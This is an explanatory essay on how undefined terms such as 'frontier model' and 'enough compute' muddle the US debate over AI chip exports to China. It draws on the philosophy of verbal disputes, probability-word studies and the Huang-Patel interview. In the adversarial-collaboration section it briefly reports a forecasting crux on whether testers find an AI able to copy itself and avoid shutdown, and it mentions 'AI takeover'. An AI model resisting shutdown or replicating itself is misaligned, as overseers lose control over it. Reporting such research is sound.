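# Undefined terms in the policy debate over AI chips and China

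## The dispute over selling AI chips to China

In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales to China of advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI), and American officials, companies and researchers have argued about the policy ever since. They disagree partly about facts, such as how many chips China has and how good its AI models are, and partly because they use the same words differently. People on every side talk about "frontier models", whether China has "enough compute" and how far "behind" it is, but they often mean different things by these phrases, so two people can seem to contradict each other when each is right by their own definition. Loosely, a frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date, and compute is the computing power that goes into AI, but these definitions are too imprecise to settle a question of export policy.

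### What the chips do

An AI chip is a processor that performs a huge number of simple calculations at the same time. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Nvidia, the Californian company that dominates the market, first made GPUs for computer games. It turned towards AI after 2012, when researchers at the University of Toronto used its chips to build AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise what a photograph shows (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026).

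Chips for games turned out to suit AI because an AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters. To produce an answer, a computer turns the user's text into numbers, multiplies them by the parameters and adds up the products, repeating this through many layers. One such multiplication or addition, on numbers with a decimal point, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training is how a developer finds good values for the parameters. The computer runs the model on a piece of text, measures how badly it predicted the next word, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over trillions of words. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions from it.

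FLOP measures an amount of work. The almost identical abbreviation FLOPS, or FLOP per second, measures a speed, and people use "compute" for both. Take an imaginary chip with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and a developer who runs 10,000 of them for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40 percent of that speed. The training run comes to

10^15 × 10,000 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

A developer with half as many chips can reach the same total in 200 days. So a shortage of chips delays a training run of a given size but does not, in theory, prevent it. The shortage does make much larger runs impractical.

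A shortage of chips is harder to make up for in inference. Suppose that each word the finished model writes takes 10^12 FLOP. The same 10,000 chips, again at 40 percent of top speed, then produce 4 million words a second, enough for 80,000 copies of the model writing 50 words a second each. Half the chips can run only half as many copies at that speed, and waiting doesn't make up the difference. Real chips often run models more slowly than this because their processors have to wait for data. *Where the Chips Fall*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) guide to the early controls, compares the processor to a fast assembly-line worker held up by slow deliveries.

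CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 25,000 GPUs, and cites expert estimates that a single frontier model could require millions of chips by 2030. Chips also affect model quality indirectly, because researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better training methods. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, emphasizes that more compute allows more experiments, and that the more efficient methods they produce get more out of the same chips.

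### The controls since 2022

The Biden administration's rules of October 2022 required a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. They also covered chip-design software, chipmaking machines and parts for those machines, so that China could not easily make replacements. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips modified to stay just under the legal limit. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces these rules, changed the criteria to cover them. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explained that BIS considered the modified chips nearly as good for training as the originals, and that the new criteria covered far more than the chips a developer needs for frontier models, including some gaming chips. In 2024 BIS extended the controls to the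 fast memory that AI processors depend on.

A week before it left office in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended controls to the weights (the trained parameters) of closed AI models as well as to chips (Fortune, 2025). In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In April, it had also halted exports of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to fit under the American limits for China, but it reversed that decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

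In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a powerful chip though not its most advanced, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US government. BIS put this policy into a rule in January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). Officials review applications case by case, and the exporter must certify, among other things, that the sale will not delay any American customer's order. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the administration had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies by the end of May. But Nvidia reported in August that the Chinese government was restricting some of the H200 sales that the US had licensed.

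BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, issued on May 31, 2026, concerned Chinese companies outside China. It repeated a requirement dating from November 2023 that exporters get a licence to ship advanced chips to any firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the firm operates. National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* suggests that BIS had to repeat this because some companies may have mistaken the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule for a broader relaxation.

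A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could still rent time on one in a data centre in Malaysia, for example. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an alert from an American law firm, notes that BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules. Under a rule BIS filed on November 16, 2026, a supplier now needs a licence for chips bound for any data centre in the world that it knows will give a company from China, or from certain other countries under US restrictions, more than a set amount of capacity, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also adds licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. It took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's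 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and the public has until January 19, 2027 to comment.

Even in this dispute, some terms are unclear. BIS (2026) called the hardware "super intelligence" chips in its announcement, a term with no obvious technical meaning, and WilmerHale's lawyers note that the rule on remote access does not define "remote access".

Licensed sales of the H200 to China remain legal in early December 2026, but Nvidia has stopped shipping the chip there. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reported that the company announced the halt in November.

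### The main positions

Anthropic wants tighter controls. It argues that Chinese laboratories have the talent, energy and data to compete but lack compute, and that they have stayed close to American developers by getting around the export rules and by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic thinks that if the US government stopped both, it might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier capabilities. The company wants this lead partly for military reasons and partly because it expects developers in a very close race to cut back on safety work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also argues against trying to make China dependent on American chips. He says that China intends to build its own chip industry whatever the United States does, that this will take years, and that chips sold in the meantime only help China.

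Many in Congress agree on the policy, though not always for Anthropic's reasons. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, and its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, both opening the December 3 hearing by complaining that someone had put national security at risk. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced several export control bills. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has instead emphasized the machines that make chips, and told senators in June that controls on these were crucial to keeping the American lead.

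The best-known advocate of selling is Jensen Huang, Nvidia's president and chief executive. (He resigned in mid-November 2026, and Nvidia announced eleven days later that its board had reinstated him.) Huang (2026) told the Senate committee in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that the United States is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology. The reasoning is that engineers who build on Nvidia's chips write software for them and then find it hard to switch, whereas a ban pushes engineers towards Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, which gains customers, revenue and practice and may later compete with Nvidia abroad. Huang defended this view at length in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026, and members of the Trump administration share it.

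Nvidia and Anthropic both have money at stake. Huang has valued China's AI market at $50 billion, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers whose chip supply it wants to cut. These interests justify checking the companies' claims but are only a weak reason to reject them.

The best evidence on dependence so far is Beijing's behaviour, but it is ambiguous. If the Chinese government limits purchases of the H200 even when Washington allows them, American sellers cannot count on Chinese buyers becoming dependent on their chips, which supports Amodei's position. But the government would have less reason to limit purchases if it saw no danger of dependence, which suggests that Huang's mechanism is real and that Chinese officials have noticed it. Anthropic cites an executive at a Chinese cloud company who dismissed the worry that imported chips would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency,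 though he was speaking for an industry that wants the chips.

The two camps also agree on more than their slogans suggest. Huang accepts that national security requires some limits, and he told the Senate that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* adds that Nvidia looks to the government to decide which chips may go to countries of concern and in what quantities. Anthropic counts the worldwide spread of American technology among the "fronts" of the competition, though it ranks this below having the most capable models. Both say they want America to lead, but Anthropic mainly means how far ahead in time the best American models are of the best Chinese ones, while Huang mainly means whose hardware the world runs on. A large sale of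 chips could therefore shrink America's lead in models while extending its lead in hardware.

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London international affairs institute Chatham House, argues that both administrations' policies wrongly assume that whoever controls the chips controls AI. Its reasons are that smugglers get round the controls, developers find ways to do more with less hardware, and a country may gain more from spreading good-enough models through its economy than from training the best one. The paper recommends keeping export controls and adding three other measures: thresholds on training compute, limits on who may run which queries on a model and at what scale, and checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud. The November rule on remote access partly covers the last of these.

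Chatham House's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a strong model at far lower cost than its American competitors while the controls were in force. Anthropic answers that efficient methods multiply the value of compute and do not replace it. The two claims are compatible. DeepSeek's success is good evidence that a laboratory short of chips can build a very good model, but it is little evidence about whether the same laboratory would have built a better one with more chips. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit the computing resources of Chinese companies.

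### What the controls are for

Whether the controls have worked depends on their aim, which officials have described in several ways. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States needed "as large a lead as possible" in technologies like AI. Gina Raimondo, Biden's Commerce Secretary, told a defence forum on December 2, 2023, "We cannot let China get these chips. Period." (Martin 2023, *‘We cannot let China get these chips’*). Nine days later, she told Reuters that Nvidia "can, will and should" sell AI chips to China, since most were for commercial use, but not the most powerful ones, "which would enable China to train their frontier models" (Heng 2023, China Daily). The statements agree if "these chips" meant only the most powerful ones, but exporters had reason to be unsure. The Wire China's *The Industry View of U.S. Export Controls*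 reports that confusion in the industry peaked that month, after an interview in which Raimondo said the aim was to "stop China from developing frontier artificial intelligence models".

By March 2024, Raimondo was talking about China's military advancement (Calonzo and Heijmans, 2024). In January 2025 she spoke of keeping the American lead in AI development and chip design. The Trump administration has added other aims. Its January 2026 rule protects American buyers from shortages, and in its November announcement BIS paired national security with the worldwide adoption of American technology.

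These aims need different measurements. Assessing Sullivan's requires deciding what gap to measure, then finding its size. The choice of measure affects whether the controls appear to have worked. CSIS projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have about three times as many AI chips as China, which looks like success. But it also judged that China had enough chips to match the largest American training runs of the time, which used roughly 100,000 GPUs, if it gathered them in one place. CSIS argued that the number of chips one laboratory can assemble matters more than the national total, and by that measure the controls had not yet worked. In the same paper, it complained that analysts swing between praising and condemning the controls because they have no agreed measures.

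If the aim is worldwide adoption, the relevant measure is the American share of the market, and every blocked sale sets back that aim. If the aim is to deny AI to China's armed forces, who ends up with the chips matters, even when the number of chips is small. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) cites a Reuters report that a Chinese university with close ties to the military bought H200s in October 2026 although it was on a US blacklist. The purchase is a clear failure of a military control, but it makes almost no difference to the national balance of compute. Tracing chips to military buyers would still miss much of the military's use of AI because, according to Anthropic, China's armed forces also procure commercial models, including DeepSeek's.

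Raimondo's frontier aim can be tested only once "frontier" is defined, though it sounds the most testable of the aims. If a model counts as frontier once its training passes some fixed number of FLOP, a country with fewer or slower chips gets there later, and controls can only delay China. If a model must rank among the best in the world at the time, the standard rises as models improve, and controls could in principle keep China below it for as long as American developers keep improving. Her words to Reuters also allow a third reading, in which "their frontier models" just means the best models that China has. The Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) similarly described the November rule as a step to limit China's use of American chips to train "their best artificial intelligence models". No export control can stop China from having a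 best model, so on this reading the aim can only be to make that model worse than it would otherwise have been.

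## When a disagreement is about words: theory and experiments

Two people who agree on the facts about every model China has built could still argue over whether any of them is a "frontier" model, if one defines the term by training compute and the other by rank. Philosophers call this a verbal dispute, a disagreement that exists only because the parties use a word in different senses. William James gave the best-known example in 1907. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. The man goes round the squirrel if that means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing its front, sides and back, because the squirrel faces him the whole time.

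Few real arguments end once the terms are defined. People who argue about export controls may mean different things by "frontier" and also disagree about China, so they need a way to tell how much of the argument is about the word.

### Barring the disputed word

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers counts a dispute over a sentence as verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in it and the dispute arises entirely from that disagreement. The same sentence can therefore be the subject of a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a factual dispute between another. If two onlookers agree about how the man moved, but one thinks the animal is a squirrel and the other thinks it is a mouse, they disagree about the animal, not about the meaning of "going round".

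One way to detect a verbal dispute is to ask both parties for definitions and compare them. Chalmers thinks this works when they have definitions to give, but people use many words well without any. In *Moby-Dick*, Ishmael insists that the whale is a fish while accepting that, unlike other fish, it has lungs and warm blood. He and the biologist Linnaeus could agree on every fact about whales and still disagree about whether to call them fish, even if neither could define the word.

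Chalmers's test, which he calls the method of elimination, requires no definitions. The parties stop using the disputed word and its synonyms. They then look for a sentence without those words that they still disagree about, and whose truth or falsity would settle at least part of the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly about the world, and they can argue about that sentence instead. Otherwise, it was probably about the word.

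Chalmers briefly mentions the argument over whether Pluto is a planet. Suppose Ana says it is and Ben says it isn't. Without the word "planet", Ana can say that Pluto orbits the Sun and has enough gravity to make itself round, and Ben can say that it hasn't cleared away the many other icy bodies in its region of space. Each agrees with what the other says, and they could go on to discuss Pluto's mass, moons and atmosphere without finding anything to disagree about. If Ben had thought that Pluto was shaped like a potato, barring the word would have revealed that disagreement, and a photograph would have settled it.

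When each party does have a definition, they can use a quicker version, which Chalmers calls the subscript gambit. Ana and Ben replace "planet" with two new terms. A planet₁ is any round body that orbits the Sun directly. A planet₂ must also have cleared its neighbourhood, as the International Astronomical Union has required since 2006. Both now accept that Pluto is a planet₁ but not a planet₂. In other arguments, the subscripts expose a real disagreement. One person may define freedom as the ability to do what one wants (freedom₁) and another as the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices (freedom₂). They may still disagree about whether people need freedom₂ to be morally responsible.

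Chalmers doesn't think the test is mechanical. The sentence the parties find may contain another ambiguous word, which they then have to bar too. A few words may be too basic to replace. If a language's only moral word were "good", people who gave it up couldn't state their moral disagreement, though they would still have it. He also points out that agreement can be merely verbal, when two people accept the same sentence only because they understand it differently. This is easy to overlook in politics, where two senators who both want to keep China "behind" may want quite different policies.

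A natural objection is that the test leaves out what people cared about, which is whether Pluto is *really* a planet. Chalmers replies that once Ana and Ben agree on all of Pluto's properties, the only question left is how people use the word "planet." A survey of English speakers could answer that question, but it would teach astronomers nothing about Pluto. He recommends asking what job we want a concept to do and then looking for the properties that can do it.

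This seems right for Pluto, but less clearly right when something depends on the word itself, and Chalmers makes an exception for such cases. Courts have to decide what counts as murder or marriage, and if the public comes to regard a practice as torture, its attitude to that practice may change greatly. Export rules are another such case, because whether a chip meets the legal definition of an advanced chip decides whether its maker needs a licence, even if the definition doesn't interest an engineer.

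Wrongly calling a disagreement verbal can also cut short an argument worth having. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, notes that calling a philosophical dispute merely verbal seems to imply that the parties should declare it over. This could happen when someone applies the test to a chip debate, such as Huang's interview with Patel.

### Choosing a definition

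Subscripts separate the senses of a word, but a legislator who wants to regulate frontier models still has to choose one. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), the physicist Percy Bridgman proposed defining each concept by the operations used to measure it. Length, for example, is what one finds by laying a measuring rod end to end along an object. Einstein's treatment of simultaneity had impressed Bridgman. Physicists had assumed they knew what it meant for two distant events to happen at the same time, until Einstein asked how anyone would establish it and showed that the answer depends on how the observer is moving. In the looser sense common today, an operational definition specifies which measurement decides whether a term applies.

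Bridgman accepted that on this view, strictly speaking, astronomers have a different concept of length, because they can't lay rods between the stars and measure distances with light instead. Critics thought he was multiplying concepts needlessly. People measure temperature with mercury, gas and electrical resistance, and because they treat all of these as measurements of one thing, they can discover that one of the instruments is off. If "temperature" just meant the reading on a mercury thermometer, a mercury thermometer could never be wrong. Similarly, if an AI model's "capability" just meant its score on one benchmark, nobody could complain that the benchmark was a poor measure of capability. This objection probably defeats the strict form of Bridgman's view, but anyone who quotes a number can still name the measurement that produced it and leave open whether another would be better.

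Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher of science, had a more flexible idea, which he called explication and set out most fully in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). Explication means replacing a vague term with an exact one for some purpose. Carnap wanted the new concept to stay close to the old one in most uses, to have exact rules, to be fruitful (to help people state general laws) and to be as simple as the other requirements allow. In one of his examples, zoologists replaced the everyday concept of fish, which once included whales, with a narrower one that excludes them, because the animals it covers have much more in common.

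A replacement of this kind can be better or worse for its purpose, but not true or false. P. F. Strawson objected that Carnap was changing the subject, because someone puzzled by the everyday concept gets an answer about a different one. This is a serious objection in philosophy. In policy, people mostly want to decide something, so it matters less as long as they remember what the definition was for. A threshold that works well for deciding which developers must report safety tests could be useless for judging whether China is catching up.

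Carnap and Bridgman both treated choosing a definition as something to do calmly, before an argument starts. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell argued in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013) that people often make the choice during an argument, without saying so. In an example they take from the philosopher Peter Ludlow, two sports fans who know everything about the career of the racehorse Secretariat argue about whether he was an athlete. If they couldn't use the word "athlete", they would have no disagreement left about the horse. Plunkett and Sundell think the fans would still disagree about whether the concept of an athlete should include animals, and that each promotes an answer by using the word that way. They call this metalinguistic negotiation. The outcome can matter because people honour athletes and put them on lists of the century's greatest.

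Chalmers's test would classify the fans' argument as verbal. He doesn't count a disagreement that remains once the word is barred if it bears on the original sentence only through the word's meaning, as when Ana and Ben disagree about which use of "planet" is most helpful to science. But he accepts that what people ought to count as torture can be a serious practical question, so he is closer to Plunkett and Sundell than he seems. In practice the test needs a second step, which is to ask the parties what they think should happen to the things the barred word covers. If one person wants a ban on selling chips for "frontier" training and another wants only a reporting duty, they disagree about bans, and they can say so without using "frontier". The weak point in Plunkett and Sundell's account is that many people would deny having the argument it attributes to them. Someone who says that a horse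 can't be an athlete usually thinks he is talking about horses, not about how to use the word "athlete".

### How far meanings vary

All this matters only if people use the same words differently and fail to notice. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tested this with ordinary animal names and the names of politicians. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States online and gave each one a single target, such as a finch, with 36 pairs of other animals. For each pair, participants chose which animal was more similar to the target, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Every pair came up twice, and people gave the same answer the second time in 88 percent of cases, so they were not just guessing. Each time, they also estimated how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

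The researchers then sorted people with the same target into groups that gave similar answers, using a statistical model that keeps the number of groups small unless the data support more. With samples of about 100 people, they found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. To estimate how many they had missed, they used ecologists' method for estimating the number of unseen species. If f₁ groups have one member and f₂ groups have two, the basic formula adds roughly f₁²/(2f₂) to the number found. For example, if ten groups were found, four with one member and two with two, the estimate would be 10 + 16/4 = 14. Marti and colleagues conclude that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning in the population. The chance that two randomly chosen people belonged to the same group was between 14 and 70 percent for the animals, depending on the word,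 and between 13 and 33 percent for the politicians. A second experiment, in which 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions such as whether a finch is smart, produced similar numbers of groups.

These counts are easy to overinterpret. Two people who disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin will still call the same birds finches, and most of us wouldn't say they mean different things by "finch". The researchers also acknowledge that people in the second experiment may have differed over the meaning of adjectives like "interesting".

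The participants' guesses about each other are more relevant to policy. Over most of the range of actual agreement, they expected about two-thirds of other people to agree with them, and most thought they were in the majority even when almost nobody agreed. People may well misjudge agreement about "frontier" even more than they did about finches, though the experiment did not test specialists using the vocabulary of their own field.

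### "Serious possibility"

Specialists have made the same mistake. Sherman Kent described a case in *Words of Estimative Probability*. In March 1951, the board that oversaw the American government's National Intelligence Estimates, of which Kent was a member, called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states a "serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the board meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean something much less likely. Kent then asked the other board members, and their answers ranged from a 20% to an 80% chance of attack. They had worked over the text and approved the same sentence, but had agreed largely on its wording.

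Kent was writing from memory more than a decade later, but a survey from the same period supports him. For *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, David Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers what percentage each of a long list of expressions conveyed. He counted an expression as having an agreed meaning if at least 70 percent of the answers fell within ten points of the most common one. "Probably" passed easily, with 90 percent of the analysts giving a figure within ten points of 75. "Serious possibility" failed, with only 49 percent of analysts and 55 percent of policy officers within ten points of their own group's most common answer. Some imprecise words therefore cause more trouble than others, and the only way to find out which is to check them one by one. Wark suspected that some people who disliked numerical definitions hadn't returned the questionnaire,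 so his survey can't show how widespread the dislike was.

Kent had met the dislike himself. He and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table that tied five phrases to odds. "Probable" meant 75 percent, give or take about 12 percentage points. Some offices pinned the table to the wall. Other colleagues, whom Kent called the poets, accused him of bogus precision. They wanted to keep phrases like "may well", which let a writer suggest odds that he couldn't defend if asked. Theirs was an early form of the objection that vagueness is useful. Kent gave up on getting everyone to accept a fixed vocabulary.

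American intelligence agencies later adopted a table of this kind, in which "likely" means 55 to 80 percent. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested whether such tables work. The researchers showed 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, eight statements from American intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. One group saw the official range in brackets beside the probability word, a second could click a link to the table, a third could hover over the word to see the range, and a fourth got no guidance. The researchers scored each answer by how much the reader's range overlapped with the official one. The average was 66 percent for readers who saw the brackets and 32 percent for those with no guidance. Neither the link nor the hover text helped much.

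This scoring was rather harsh. A reader who took "likely" to mean 60 to 75 percent scored only 60 percent because the official range is wider, even though it includes the reader's whole range. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, reanalysed the data and counted what share of the reader's range fell inside the official one. Agreement rose to 82 percent with brackets, 60 percent with either the link or the hovering text, and 51 percent with no guidance. The order barely changed, which makes the result more convincing. A definition in a separate table helps somewhat, but one printed next to the word helps much more. Writers discussing "frontier models" would probably do better to put the measurement in the same sentence than in a glossary.

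Official definitions can also conflict. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares the scales of three international bodies. "Likely" means 66 to 90 percent at the European Food Safety Authority, 66 to 100 percent at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and 60 to 90 percent at NATO. An event with a 58 percent chance is likely in an American intelligence report but not in a NATO one, so an official who reads both could mistake the difference in definitions for a disagreement between analysts.

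### Whether shared terms bring people together

Readers who agree on what "likely" means may still disagree about whether an attack is likely. One of several methods meant to help with such disagreements is double crux, taught by the Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian organisation that runs workshops on reasoning. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view of the larger issue, and a double crux is one that would change both people's views. Suppose that Ana wants a bypass round her town because she thinks most of the traffic is passing through, and Ben opposes it because he thinks most of the traffic is local. They can count cars instead of arguing about the bypass. They first have to agree on what counts as passing through, so the method depends on operational definitions. It also works only if the two people happen to share a crux, and counting cars will not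 change Ben's mind if his real objection is the noise.

Scientists have a more formal procedure, adversarial collaboration, in which researchers with opposing views design a study together, agree beforehand on what evidence would settle the matter and publish the result whoever turns out to be right. According to *Bioethics and the value of disagreement*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman pioneered it because he was tired of seeing scholars talk past each other. It seems to change minds only some of the time. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked scholars who had taken part whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34 percent reported a change, 24 percent reported none and 41 percent gave a complicated answer. Some of this last group said they had learned when their opponent's theory holds and when their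 own does. These are the participants' own accounts, and people are not always good judges of whether they have changed their minds.

*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) describes the closest thing to an experiment on a dispute about AI. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The eleven sceptics were two specialists and nine "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. The eleven worried participants were all specialists. Participants read, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

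The organisers defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse beginning before 2100 in which, for at least a million years, the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below one million. Even with this definition, the median sceptic's estimate only moved from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent, and the median worried participant's from 25 percent to 20 percent. Many of those who changed their estimates didn't attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle to agreement. The groups also agreed that powerful AI was likely to arrive by 2100, with a median estimate of around 90 percent in both.

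The participants also searched for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink a gap of 22.7 percentage points by about 1.2 points, or 5 percent. The two groups' strongest cruxes mostly differed. Those of the worried participants concerned progress in making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, while those of the sceptics concerned lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Popular topics such as AI's near-term effect on the economy were weak cruxes for both groups.

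Five percent sounds like a failure, but there is a mathematical reason to expect small numbers. Suppose that a worried person puts the risk at 20 percent and a sceptic at 1 percent, and that both see a one-in-four chance that testers will find the dangerous abilities. If they do, the worried person will move to 35 percent and the sceptic to 2.5 percent. If they don't, the forecasts will fall to 15 and 0.5 percent. The gap is 19 points now and will become either 32.5 or 14.5, and its expected size is

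0.25 × 32.5 + 0.75 × 14.5 = 19 points.

If two people agree about how likely each answer to a question is, learning the answer won't shrink the expected gap between their forecasts, as long as the worried person remains the more worried one. This is because each person's forecast today is already the average of the forecasts they would make after hearing the answer. For a crux to bring them together on average, they have to disagree about how likely each answer is. A definition that both sides of the chip dispute accept will therefore do little to bring them together if it leads to a measurement whose result they already agree on.

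An earlier and larger tournament that the institute's researchers ran in 2022 illustrates the problem. Specialists and superforecasters often made similar near-term predictions about AI but disagreed about extinction, and months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions, on AI and other subjects, had answers. The two groups had been about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated progress in AI.

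Changing the question narrowed the gap much more than discussion did. When the institute asked about the next thousand years, and included huge falls in population and very low human well-being as well as extinction, the medians were 30 percent for the sceptics and 40 percent for the worried group. Much of the disagreement was about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The participants knew which question they were answering, so their dispute was not verbal. But a reader who saw only the figures for 2100 could easily have concluded that the sceptics thought AI was safe, when many of them considered their own forecasts worryingly high.

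All 22 participants worked with defined questions, so the study can't show how much the definitions helped. Without the definitions, they might have disagreed even more. The institute suspects that better definitions would change some results, and says that its definition of an "AI takeover" may not match people's intuitions about which futures are bad. The chip dispute should be easier to settle than a forecast for 2100 in one respect, because many of the facts at issue, such as how many chips China has, already exist, and people could look for them now instead of waiting decades. But Huang and Amodei have much more to lose by changing their minds than the forecasters did, because they argue in public with their companies' revenue at stake, while the forecasters took part anonymously.

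## A recorded debate: Jensen Huang and Dwarkesh Patel, April 2026

In *Jensen Huang*, the transcript of his April 2026 interview with Nvidia's chief executive, Dwarkesh Patel said he hadn't decided whether selling AI chips to China was a good idea, but that he liked to argue against his guests. He had already put the opposite case to Dario Amodei. He and Huang then argued about China for about 37 minutes without either of them defining a term, and Huang at one point called Patel's position childish.

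A transcript is useful for finding verbal disputes because it records what people said in order, so a reader can see a word change meaning between a question and its answer. This one can show that this happened between two well-informed people, but not how often it happens among officials or senators. Huang was also answering on the spot, and may have said things he would put differently in writing.

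### The exchange

Patel began with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had announced a few days earlier and was keeping from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system designed to be secure. Patel asked whether it would threaten the United States if China had the chips to train such a model and run millions of copies.

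This was two questions, one about training and one about inference, and Huang answered the one about training. He said Anthropic had trained Mythos on "fairly mundane capacity, and a fairly mundane amount of it", and that China had plenty of such capacity. Anthropic has since published information about its training compute that is relevant to whether that compute was "mundane". Huang added that China makes at least 60 percent of the world's "mainstream" chips and has abundant energy and half of the world's AI researchers. He thought the safest response was for American and Chinese researchers to talk and agree on what not to use AI for.

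Patel replied that Chinese factories were stuck at 7 nanometres, an older generation of chipmaking, because export controls kept them from getting the newest machines. He said that, by some estimates, China had a tenth of the FLOP that the United States had. He granted that China could eventually train a model like Mythos, but he cared about who got there first and how many copies they could run. Because Anthropic was first, he said, it could give American companies a month to repair their software before releasing the model. He thought the number of copies mattered because a million AI hackers would be much more dangerous than a thousand.

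"We should always be first and we should always have more," Huang said. But he thought Patel's worry made sense only if China had no compute at all. If it had some, the question was how much the dangerous use required, and Huang said of China that "they've already reached that threshold and beyond". He said Chinese developers could connect four or ten times as many weaker chips, since energy cost them almost nothing and they had empty data centres with the power on. He also said a 7-nanometre chip was about as good as Nvidia's Hopper generation, which developers had used to train most of today's models.

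They repeated their arguments for a long time after that. When Patel tried to say what he thought the crux was, Huang said it was that Patel went to extremes and believed America would lose everything if China got any compute at all. Patel said he didn't believe in a "key threshold of compute", only that "any marginal compute is helpful". Huang didn't dispute this, but asked Patel to acknowledge that "any marginal sales" help the American technology industry.

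### Thresholds and margins

Huang was making a threshold claim, that China has enough compute for a stated purpose. Patel was making a marginal claim, that more compute would make Chinese AI more capable or more widely used, however much China already has. Both claims can be true. Suppose that training one model like Mythos takes 100,000 chips for three months, and that China has a million such chips and the United States has ten million. China would then have ten times the chips it needs to meet Huang's threshold. It would also have only a tenth of the American total, as Patel said, and another 500,000 chips would let its developers run 50% more copies of any model they had trained.

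A claim about how much compute is enough needs a stated purpose, and Huang's covered only part of what Patel had asked about. The compute needed to train a given model can be roughly estimated, but no fixed amount is enough to run it, because twice as many chips can run twice as many copies.

Patel's claim has the opposite problem, which is that hardly anyone could deny it. An extra chip helps a little, but Huang pointed out that the same logic would apply to ordinary processors, memory and electricity. Patel answered, correctly, that the United States does restrict the technology for making the most advanced memory, but that doesn't really address the objection. A marginal claim becomes useful for policy once it includes the size of the effect, such as how many months sooner China would have a certain model if Nvidia sold it a certain number of chips. Patel never gave such an estimate, and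 Huang never asked for one.

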